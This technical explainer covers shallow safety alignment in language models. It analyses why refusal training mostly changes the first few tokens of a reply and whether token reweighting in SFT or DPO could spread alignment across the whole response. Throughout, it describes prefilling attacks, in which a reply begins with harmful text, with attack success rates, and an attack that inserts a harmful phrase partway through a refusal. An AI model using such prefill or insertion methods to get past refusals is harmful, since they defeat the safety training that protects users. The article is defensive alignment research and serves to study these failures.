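# Token reweighting and selective-token training for spreading alignment across a response

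## Shallow alignment and what a token weight is

Token reweighting trains a language model with some tokens of a response counting more than others. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Selective-token training is the limiting case, where some tokens count fully and the rest don't count at all. Much of the recent work on both methods aims at better mathematics and code, but they could also address a weakness in safety training. Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to change the first few tokens of its reply far more than the later ones, so once something pushes the model past those first tokens, it often carries on with the harmful answer. If the later tokens get too little of the training signal, giving them more weight might spread alignment over the whole response, or it might only concentrate it in a different set of tokens.

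### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write a reply it draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

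Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before position $t$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token has its own share of a training loss.

A base model, fresh from pretraining on large amounts of text, continues whatever it is given and has little tendency to refuse. The simplest way to change that is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect example responses and train the model to raise their probability, token by token. The loss is

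$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token that the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. In safety training, the examples are typically harmful requests paired with refusals. The prefix $y_{<t}$ in every term comes from the example rather than the model's own output, so a loss over refusals contains only contexts in which the reply so far is a refusal.

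### Preference training and the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen ($y^w$) and one rejected ($y^l$). It rewards the model for making the chosen response gain probability relative to the rejected one. The yardstick for "gain" is a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy that training never updates, usually the model as SFT left it. Rafailov and colleagues write the loss with whole-response probabilities, but the product rule above lets each of them break up into tokens:

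$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{t} \delta^w_t - \beta \sum_{t} \delta^l_t\Bigr), \qquad \delta_t = \log \frac{p_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives a token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. The logarithm of their ratio, $\delta_t$, is the token's log-ratio. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over many pairs.

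In the gradient of this loss, the same factor multiplies every token's gradient in both responses. This factor is large when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If training starts from the reference model, all log-ratios are initially zero and the factor is one half for every pair. Plain DPO can therefore weight some pairs more than others, but it has no separate weight for each token within a pair.

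The constant $\beta$ comes from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximise a reward while paying a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that, right after a harmful request, an aligned model gives "I" probability 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then

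$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{aligned} \,\|\, \text{base}) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

The KL divergence between two identical distributions is zero. The order of the two models matters, so swapping them here gives a different value, 1.36. A real calculation covers the whole vocabulary, and repeating it at each position in a response gives the per-position KL divergence.

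### The 2024 evidence for shallow alignment

This line of work began in June 2024 with *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, with their unaligned base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI safety benchmark. They then computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token distributions at every position in each answer.

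For both families, the divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Qi and colleagues describe this as alignment spending most of its KL "budget" on the opening of the reply. The phrase is a little loose, because the KL penalty in preference training applies to text the model itself writes, and an aligned model rarely writes these harmful answers. The curve supports the narrower but more worrying conclusion that a few tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the next word much as the base model would.

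Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which had received no safety training, and found that they gave far less harmful output when forced to begin the reply with a refusal. With no forced opening, Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B on 85.4%. The rates fell to 16.4% and 8.7% when the reply had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% and 1.0% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned versions nearly always open this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. So a model can pass an ordinary refusal test after training that does little more than raise the probability of a few opening words.

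It does much worse on a prefilled-reply test, in which the reply already begins with harmful text and the model must continue it. The attack success rate here is the share of continuations that GPT-4 judges harmful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was near zero with nothing prefilled and rose as follows.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
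| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the damage comes from the first five tokens, which fits the KL curve.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that others had already noticed similar token-wise patterns. They contributed the name, shallow safety alignment, and connected several known attacks to the pattern. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) later formally defined it by two conditions in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Up to some early position, the aligned model closely matches the refusals in the training data, and beyond some later position, its next-token distribution is almost the same as the base model's.

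The finding has held up on newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured a per-position KL divergence on Llama-3.1-8B that falls from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within the first twenty tokens. A four-token prefill succeeded against the instruction-tuned version 47.5% of the time. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report that 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% on a set of models that included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as strongly and deeply aligned, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, which look better. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they also counted a continuation as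 a failure if it drifted into harmless text without refusing.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment follows from the standard training objectives and that better optimisation would not fix it.

### The general weighted loss

A token weight $w_t$ is a number that multiplies one response token's term in the training loss, and so its gradient. For supervised fine-tuning the general form is

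$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, use this formula as a common frame for fine-tuning methods. Plain SFT sets every $w_t$ to one, while token selection restricts the weights to zero and one. Many methods compute $w_t$ from the model's own current predictions. If the gradient also flowed through the weight, the model could lower its loss by changing the weight instead of learning the token. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, therefore treat the weight as a constant during each gradient step. They also point out that a non-negative weight can strengthen, weaken or remove the push towards the example's token, but cannot reverse it.

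Setting every weight to one sounds like treating all tokens alike, and in the loss it does. The gradients still come out unequal. Just before a model produces probabilities it produces a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. For the token that appears in the example, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - 1$, as Li and colleagues set out. Its size is one minus the token's probability, so the least expected tokens get the hardest push. Take a short refusal with invented probabilities:

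| Token | Probability under the model | Loss with $w_t = 1$ | Size of push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| fulfill | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| your | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| request | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two tokens account for 72% of the total push, although all five have the same weight. "Request" would need nearly twenty times the weight of "I" to get the same push.

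Real responses are probably less lopsided than this toy one. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base Llama models assign to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening positions and levelled off at around 0.5, by their estimate, so each later token still produces a sizeable gradient on its logits. The gradient on the parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects each logit.

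Qi and colleagues measured that parameter gradient directly at each token position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, using the ordinary unweighted loss. The gradient was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The next-token distributions also changed most at those early positions, and after six gradient steps the share of harmful outputs had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Equal token weights can therefore produce very unequal gradients when training undoes alignment, but this result alone doesn't show that the same happens in the training that created the alignment.

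In DPO, a weight can multiply each token's log-ratio. Because the log-ratios are inside $\sigma$, changing one token's weight also changes the factor that scales the gradient for every token in the pair.

### Three things that "spreading the signal" can mean

Proposals to spread alignment across a response conflate three aims. The first is more even gradients, so that a few positions no longer supply most of the update. The second is a more even change in distributions, so that the aligned model differs from the base model at late positions as well as early ones. The third is safe behaviour from any point in a reply, so that the model stops helping with the harm however far the reply has got and however it got there.

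The goal is safe behaviour. Evenly spread gradients and a flat KL curve are useful indicators because they take little compute to measure and may show which parts of the response training has not reached, but they do not by themselves make anyone safer.

"Any point" is a demanding standard. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful span, such as "To make a bomb, you can", in the middle of a refusal, and the model could switch to the harmful answer even after a long safe opening. Measuring depth from the first token does not capture this failure. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse partway through a harmful reply do better at modest depths but degrade as the harmful text gets longer. They conclude that such training only moves the failure point later in the response.

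Equalizing gradients across a response can still fail to spread alignment across it, because token weights only rescale terms already in the loss. In SFT on ordinary refusals, every late term trains the model to continue a refusal, and no reweighting adds a term that trains it to break off a harmful reply. DPO is better suited to this when the rejected response is harmful, because its loss then includes harmful contexts. But in those contexts it trains the model only to lower the probability of the next harmful token, and the freed probability could go to a refusal or to a paraphrase of the same harmful instructions.

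The KL curve shows how far the aligned model has moved from the base model, but not whether it has become safer. Qi and colleagues added this caution in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, where they called KL divergence "a neutral measure of distributional differences" and relied on attack tests to assess safety. Researchers still use the curve as evidence of depth. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on a safety method for reasoning models, reports KL divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. The low values on general prompts are useful because they rule out a model that has drifted on all prompts.

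A signed measure is more informative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes unsafe responses and computes how much lower each token's log-probability is under the aligned model than under an unaligned one. Its staged training raised the average reduction over positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less likely than under the unaligned model to about 8,000 times less likely. Robustness to prefilled replies improved along with this measure in the same experiments, but making one harmful wording less likely is not the same as refusing.

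They need not always move together, and the concentration can also shift without spreading. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request and then commits to a decision at a particular token. The divergence between the aligned model and its unaligned counterpart grows over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades, so by this comparison the concentration has moved later in the response. But both models differ sharply from the base model at the first position and stay apart from it throughout, so measuring divergence from the base model would make the same training appear to have changed the whole response.

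## Why the training signal gathers in the first tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability tend to produce the largest gradients. After a harmful request, a base model usually assigns low probability to the start of a refusal, but once the response begins with "I cannot", it usually assigns high probability to the rest of the sentence. The opening of a refusal therefore produces large gradients and the rest produces small ones. This is the simplest explanation of shallow alignment. A second explanation attributes it to the point at which a response's harmfulness is determined, and a third to how gradients propagate through a long response. The difference matters for token reweighting because a weight can enlarge a small gradient but not a gradient of zero.

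### The gradient at the logits

At each position the model computes a logit $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If the example's token is $k$, the cross-entropy loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, and the first term adds $-1$ for the example's token alone. In vector form,

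$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the one-hot target, a vector with a one for token $k$ and zeros everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logit of the example's token up by $1 - p_k$ and pushes every other logit down by that token's own probability. The other probabilities also add up to $1 - p_k$, which makes the total push, or L1 norm,

$$\|p - e_k\|_1 = (1 - p_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j = 2(1 - p_k)$$

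The norm is close to 2 for a token to which the model gave a probability near 0, and close to 0 for one to which it gave a probability near 1. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same vector for reinforcement learning, up to its sign and a multiplier, and uses its Euclidean length. That length depends a little on how the remaining probability is distributed. It is about $1 - p_k$ if the remainder is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, and $\sqrt{2}(1 - p_k)$ if a single other token has all of it.

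Take a six-token refusal with invented probabilities under a base model:

| Token | Probability | L1 norm of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| that | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The norms add up to 3.74, and the first two tokens account for 3.36 of that, or 90%. The full stop would need 98 times the weight of "I" for their weighted norms to be equal.

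The first tokens' share of the gradient also depends on the length of the response. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that runs to 325 tokens. If the first two tokens of such a refusal had the probabilities in the table and every other token had a probability of 0.99, the later tokens would contribute 323 × 0.02 = 6.46, and the share of the first two would drop to 34%. This estimate is rough because adding norms ignores direction, and gradients from different positions can partly cancel. Still, the later tokens' combined gradient can be large even when each token's gradient is small.

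### From logits to parameters

Training adjusts parameters, and the logits change as a result. By the chain rule, a token's parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J^\top (p - e_k)$$

where the Jacobian $J$ records how much each logit changes with each parameter. $J$ varies with the context, so two tokens with the same probability can produce parameter gradients of different sizes.

Yang and colleagues try to bound this effect by assuming that every layer stretches or shrinks small changes by a factor between two positive constants. The gradient that reaches any layer's activations then lies between two fixed multiples of the token's weight times $1 - p_k$. But these multiples can be very far apart. If each of 32 layers can scale a change by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, they differ by a factor of more than 600, so a token with probability 0.99 could still have a larger gradient than one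 with probability 0.02 without violating the bound.

Their measurements are better evidence. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles and found that the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p_k$. When they updated the model only on tokens with probability below 0.25, the probabilities of high-probability tokens changed more than when they updated it on those high-probability tokens themselves. This can happen because all positions share the same parameters, so a large gradient at one position also changes the probabilities at others. The experiment used reasoning responses rather than refusals, but the derivation does not depend on the subject of the response.

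*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows a single small training step, of size $\eta$, all the way back to the probabilities:

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta\, \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) K \,(p - e_k), \qquad K = J J^\top$$

The factor on the right is the push on the logits. The matrix $K$ describes how the network turns that push into logit changes, and the factor on the left is the softmax's sensitivity, which is how far the probabilities move when the logits change. With a two-token vocabulary, every entry of the left-hand factor has size $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when one token has probability 0.99, so the same change in logits moves the confident prediction about 25 times less. A confident position therefore responds weakly to gradients from elsewhere, and it also produces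 little gradient of its own.

### When the model already predicts the rest

In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues built a theorem on this effect. They use the term autoregressive consistency for a model's tendency to continue a response along the branch it has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a dataset if, for every example and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives each next token of the example a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They assume this holds on safety-training data for both refusals and harmful answers.

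The argument starts with the softmax's sensitivity. If the model gives one token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the Frobenius norm of the sensitivity matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Assume further that the norm of the Jacobian is at most some constant $C$. Then each late term of the SFT loss has a parameter gradient smaller than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

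The DPO gradient is a scaled difference between the same kind of token gradients for the chosen and rejected responses, so a similar bound applies.

The argument so far covers the first training step, which starts from the base model. An update that comes mostly from the early tokens barely changes the next-token distributions later in the response, so the late tokens are still near-certain afterwards, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues repeat the argument step by step and conclude that training changes the opening of a response and leaves later next-token distributions close to the base model's.

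The bound on the individual gradients can be tightened. Working directly from $p - e_k$ gives $\sqrt{2}\,C\epsilon$, which at $\epsilon = 0.01$ is about $0.014C$ instead of $0.14C$. So if the assumption holds, late tokens have even smaller gradients than the theorem states.

The theorem also depends heavily on a cap on the learning rate. The cap is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so the total distance the parameters can move is limited. A model whose parameters move only a short distance won't change much at any position. The analysis shows why confident positions should change least, but it can't show that they stay unchanged through a long training run that takes the model far from its starting point.

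The assumption that later tokens are nearly certain is more doubtful. In the measurements by Lyu and colleagues, the probabilities of later tokens levelled off at only around 0.5. The logit norm $2(1 - p_k)$ is linear in the probability, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average norm of 1.0. No token's norm can exceed 2, so the first token's norm is at most about twice the late average, far below the 98-fold gap in the six-token example. If parameter gradients on the same data are much more uneven than that, the Jacobian or cancellation between tokens must account for the difference.

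Lyu and colleagues call the measurement only a "soft empirical analogue" of the strict assumption, and point out that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many different words could continue the same thought. That reasonably supports the idea that a model stays on its branch, but it gives less support to the claim about gradients, because cross-entropy rewards only the exact token in the example. A model can assign almost all its probability to refusing while splitting it between "assist" and "help" for the next word, and that split produces a sizeable gradient even though either word would continue the refusal. In that case the late tokens do supply a training signal, but much of it concerns phrasing.

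Whichever version holds, the late gradients are small but not zero, so a larger weight can undo the suppression. If a late token's gradient is of order $\epsilon$, a weight of order $1/\epsilon$ makes it comparable to the gradients of the opening tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out such weights, since it covers only losses that weight every token equally. But the extra gradient can change little at a position where the model is truly near-certain, because a probability of 0.99 can only rise to 1.

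### When nothing later can change the harm

In March 2026, Young derived the concentration from the reinforcement learning objective instead of from the model's confidence. In this derivation, a function gives every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected score over replies the model itself writes, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first $t$ tokens. At every token $h_t$ may rise or fall, but averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, it equals its previous value $h_{t-1}$. A process with this property is a martingale. Young uses it to split the gradient of expected harm into one term per position:

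$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\!\left(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The gradient at position $t$ is the covariance between the expected harm after the next token and the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. Changes in expected harm at other positions do not contribute, because the prefix determines the earlier ones and the later ones average to zero.

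For a choice between two tokens $a$ and $b$, the covariance with respect to the logit of $a$ is $p_a p_b (h_a - h_b)$. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time, after which the expected harm is 0.85, and with "I" 20% of the time, after which it is 0.05. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, so training lowers the probability of "Sure". Now suppose the word after "Sure" is either "here" or "thing", and the expected harm is 0.85 either way. The covariance is zero whatever the two probabilities are, so training favors neither word.

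Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ such that the first $k$ tokens completely determine the harm score. Positions beyond the horizon contribute exactly zero to the gradient of expected harm. Replies without a sharp horizon can be analyzed using the harm information $I_t$, the average squared change in expected harm at position $t$. Summed over all positions, $I_t$ equals the total variance of the harm score. In the example above, if every finished reply scores either 0 or 1, the first word accounts for 48% of that variance. The gradient at a position is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$, so a position with a hundredth of the harm information has a bound one tenth as large. Young also derives that, when the weight on harm is small and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most of order $I_t$. Young predicts in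 an appendix that, with shared parameters, late distributions can change too, in ways unrelated to harm.

The prefix experiments of Qi and colleagues give estimates of $h_t$ for a base model, averaged over harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B wrote harmful output 14.4% of the time after "I apologize", but only 2.1% of the time after "I apologize, but I cannot". So when a reply opens with a refusal, whether it will be harmful is mostly settled within a few words, though not in the first two. The late divergence peak in *ShallowDefend* also fits Young's account, because it lies near the token where the model commits to a decision, and overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe.

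The evidence is less clear for responses that begin harmfully. Even after forty prefilled harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully only 57% of the time. Either the outcome was by then certain for each instruction but differed between instructions, or it was still largely uncertain. If it was uncertain, later tokens did carry information about harm, and something other than the horizon kept training from using it.

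The training signal probably gathers in the first tokens because harmful prefixes are rare. The covariance at position $t$ is averaged over prefixes that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful one. Qi and colleagues give the same reason why reinforcement learning fails to penalise the shortcut. If a harmful prefix has a probability of one in ten thousand, its contribution shrinks by that factor, and most training batches won't contain it. In principle a weight of ten thousand would compensate, but it can multiply only the terms that are in the batch.

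Beyond the harm horizon, even that theoretical remedy fails, because the average gradient is zero and any finite weight times zero is zero. This can be hard to see in practical reinforcement learning. GRPO, which Yang and colleagues used in their experiments, samples several replies to each prompt, compares each reply's score with the group's average, and then gives every token of a reply the same multiplier, called the advantage. Tokens past the horizon therefore get a non-zero gradient in any single sample. That gradient averages to zero over many samples, so a larger weight on those positions adds noise without adding information about harm. A weight that depends on which token the model sampled can leave a non-zero average, but that average reflects the weighting rule rather than which token is safer.

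The zero-gradient theorem does not carry over directly to SFT or DPO on a fixed dataset, because it concerns expected harm over the model's own samples. Young nevertheless describes shallow alignment as the optimal result of standard objectives and counts DPO among them. In SFT, the full stop at the end of "I cannot help with that." has no effect on harm, but its logit gradient is still 0.02. In DPO, if training starts from the reference model, the log-probability gradient of every token in both responses initially has the same multiplier, $\beta/2$, regardless of what the token contributes to harm. The claim that these objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality" therefore needs a separate argument for training on fixed examples.

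### Whether the signal decays with distance

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the concentration to position itself. They measure the signal at position $t$ by the norm of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ and argue that it weakens as $t$ grows. In their account, early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies, while a later token's gradient is diluted as it passes through attention over a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect early positions collect gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

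The dependency-chain argument doesn't fit Llama and Qwen models, because they are transformers. It would suit a recurrent network, which has to pass information from token 1 to token 100 through every step in between. In a transformer, the prediction at every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects each position directly to any earlier one. The loss at token 100 reaches the parameters through the layers at its own position, along a path no longer than the path for token 1, and also through all the earlier positions. Attention over a long context may well reduce the influence of any single earlier token, but the direct path remains.

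The point about early tokens collecting gradient from many terms is partly right, because later losses do send gradients back through the model's internal states at early positions. But a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so there are no separate early parameters for those gradients to update. The gradients from a later token's loss also improve the prediction of that token, so it is still trained.

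Bach and colleagues also describe an accumulation of errors, in which early misalignment compounds and overwhelms later positions. During SFT this can't happen through the text, because the model receives the example's own tokens as its prefix (teacher forcing). A bad prediction at position 3 leaves the prefix at position 4 unchanged. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) relies on teacher forcing and a causal mask, which keeps each position from using later tokens, to analyse all the positions of a response together, comparing each with its own one-hot target. Errors can accumulate when the model generates its own text, but that doesn't explain why training gave late positions a weak signal.

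Another problem with their formula for the accumulated error is that, other things being equal, it gives a model a higher error for having moved further from the unaligned base model. The formula adds up the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each earlier position, multiplied by that position's influence on the current one. Successful refusal training produces a large divergence at the start of a reply to a harmful request.

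Token probability explains the same pattern with fewer assumptions than position does. If probability determines the size of the gradients, they should be large wherever the model assigns the target token a low probability, including late in a response. A position effect would instead make them shrink with distance from the start of the response, whatever the text.

Bach and colleagues' evidence consists mainly of KL curves and counts of tokens that the base model prefers more strongly than the aligned one does. Both decline along the response, as either account would predict. Qi and colleagues also measured large gradients at the early tokens, but in their data those tokens were also the surprising ones. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one for writing database queries and one for summarising dialogues, the gradients were again much larger at the first few tokens.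 They attributed this to the model's tendency to open harmless replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began directly with the answer.

Training on harmless data of this kind still made the model less safe. Ten gradient steps on the database task raised the share of harmful outputs from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten on the summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the shares had risen only to 14.9% and 25.5%. Most of the damage came while the model was unlearning its stock opening, which fits the probability account well.

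Results from models trained with modified methods are also evidence against a decay that depends on position alone. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, *SAVeR²* and *ShallowDefend* all report large changes well beyond the opening tokens. All three measure distributions rather than gradients, and their methods differ from plain SFT in more than one way, so they show only that training can affect late positions. A cleaner test would compare the gradients of equally probable tokens at different positions.

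The right token weights depend on which of the two accounts is correct. If gradients decay with position, the weights should rise along the response, regardless of what the tokens are. If gradients depend on how surprising each token is, those same weights would amplify late tokens that already have large gradients and would not boost predictable tokens near the start.

### What a larger weight would train

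Weighting the six tokens of "I cannot help with that." so that they contribute equally removes the gradient concentration, at least at the logits, but the loss still has no term for leaving a harmful reply. The additional gradient at the full stop makes it more likely after "I cannot help with that", where the model has already refused and was about to write the full stop anyway. Shared parameters could carry some effect over into harmful contexts, but nothing in the analyses of Lyu, Young or Bach and their colleagues suggests that this would make the model break off a harmful reply. Results from plain SFT on refusals, with equal weights, give little encouragement either. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, harmful prefixes still defeated the resulting model about three quarters of the time.

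DPO with a harmful rejected response does include harmful contexts, and reweighting can do more there than on the full stop of a refusal because a harmful token's probability has far to fall. The gradient of a rejected token has the same size as that of a chosen one, with the sign reversed. For a harmful token at a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the logits therefore has a norm of only 0.02, before the factor that the whole pair shares. The more probable a harmful continuation is, the less DPO does to make it less likely. A weight of 50 would raise the norm to 1.0, but the gradient also grows as the token's probability falls. At a probability of 0.5 the same weight would give a norm of 50, so a weight large enough to start lowering the probability has to shrink as the probability falls.

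Early tokens can also shrink the gradient that later tokens receive. DPO scales the gradient on every token in a pair by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ is the chosen response's summed log-ratio minus the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 30 cuts this factor from 0.5 to about 0.05. The loss depends only on the total margin, whether it comes from many tokens or a few. In the extreme case Qi and colleagues describe, the first harmful token has probability 0 and every later one has probability 1. The harmful response as a whole then has probability 0, yet the model will complete it once someone else supplies the first token. Smaller weights on the early log-ratios would slow the margin's growth and leave the later harmful tokens with a usable gradient for longer.

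Reweighting a token changes the size of its update but not the direction. When training lowers a rejected token, the gradient is $p - e_k$ with its sign reversed, so a descent step raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose that after "Sure, here is" the model gives "a" probability 0.90, "the" 0.08 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.0001. Lowering "a" raises the logit for "the" 800 times as much as the logit for "I", whatever the weight. Training is therefore most likely to promote another way of continuing the harmful answer.

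Changing the target token changes the direction of the gradient. If an SFT example places the refusal token "I" directly after "Sure, here is", where the model gives "I" a probability of 0.0001, the L1 norm of the logit gradient is 1.9998, close to its maximum of 2, and the token has a weight of one. Qi and colleagues built training examples of this kind, and Young's proposed recovery penalty also adds a term for harmful prefixes.

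## Measuring where the training signal lands

Reweighting changes gradients, but the goal is a model that can stop helping with harm at any point in a reply. Five measurements connect the two: the gradient norm at each position, the effective token count, the per-position KL divergence, the recovery probability, and the attack success rate by length of prefilled text. All five should be measured before training, after training with the new weights, and after training on the same data with every weight set to one. The equal-weight model is needed to distinguish the effect of the weights from the effect of more safety training. A run with randomly assigned weights is an even stricter control.

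### Gradient norms and the effective token count

The contribution of the token at position $t$ to the update has the size

$$g_t = w_t\,\bigl\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr\|$$

The measurement uses the training examples and requires one backward pass per token, so a hundred refusals of 325 tokens need 32,500 passes. The L1 norm of the gradient at the logits is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token, and computing it takes only a forward pass. It is a fair first estimate of the parameter gradient's size, since Yang and colleagues found the parameter gradient roughly proportional to $1-p$ on logic puzzles. In DPO, the sum over tokens includes both the chosen and rejected responses.

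The effective token count turns these norms into one number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t g_t\right)^2}{\sum_t g_t^2}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. The count equals the number of tokens when all contribute equally, and one when a single token supplies the whole gradient. In DPO, the factor shared by all tokens in a preference pair cancels out of the count.

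The six tokens of "I cannot help with that." had logit norms of 1.96, 1.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02. Their sum is 3.74 and the sum of their squares is 5.86, so

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3.74^2}{5.86} \approx 2.4$$

The gradient is about as concentrated as it would be if 2.4 of the six tokens shared it equally. Weighting the tokens so that their gradient norms are equal would raise this number to 6.

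The count does not show which tokens supply the gradient. Suppose a training run gives "I" and "cannot" a weight of zero and leaves the others at one. The count is then 2.7, barely different from before, but the gradient is now concentrated on "help" and "with", which supply 79% of the summed norm. The average position, with each position weighted by its norm, shows this shift by rising from 1.7 to 3.7.

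The count can be low relative to a response's length even when the later tokens supply most of the summed norm. In the 325-token refusal from the previous section, where every token after the first two had a probability of 0.99, the count is about 16, or 5% of the tokens. Yet the 323 later tokens together supply two thirds of the summed norm.

Both measurements also ignore direction, so two tokens with opposite gradients count as two even though their gradients cancel in the update. Dividing the norm of the summed gradient by the sum of the per-token norms shows how much cancels. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely.

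### KL divergence by position

For $N$ prompts with fixed responses, the curve is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<t})\right)$$

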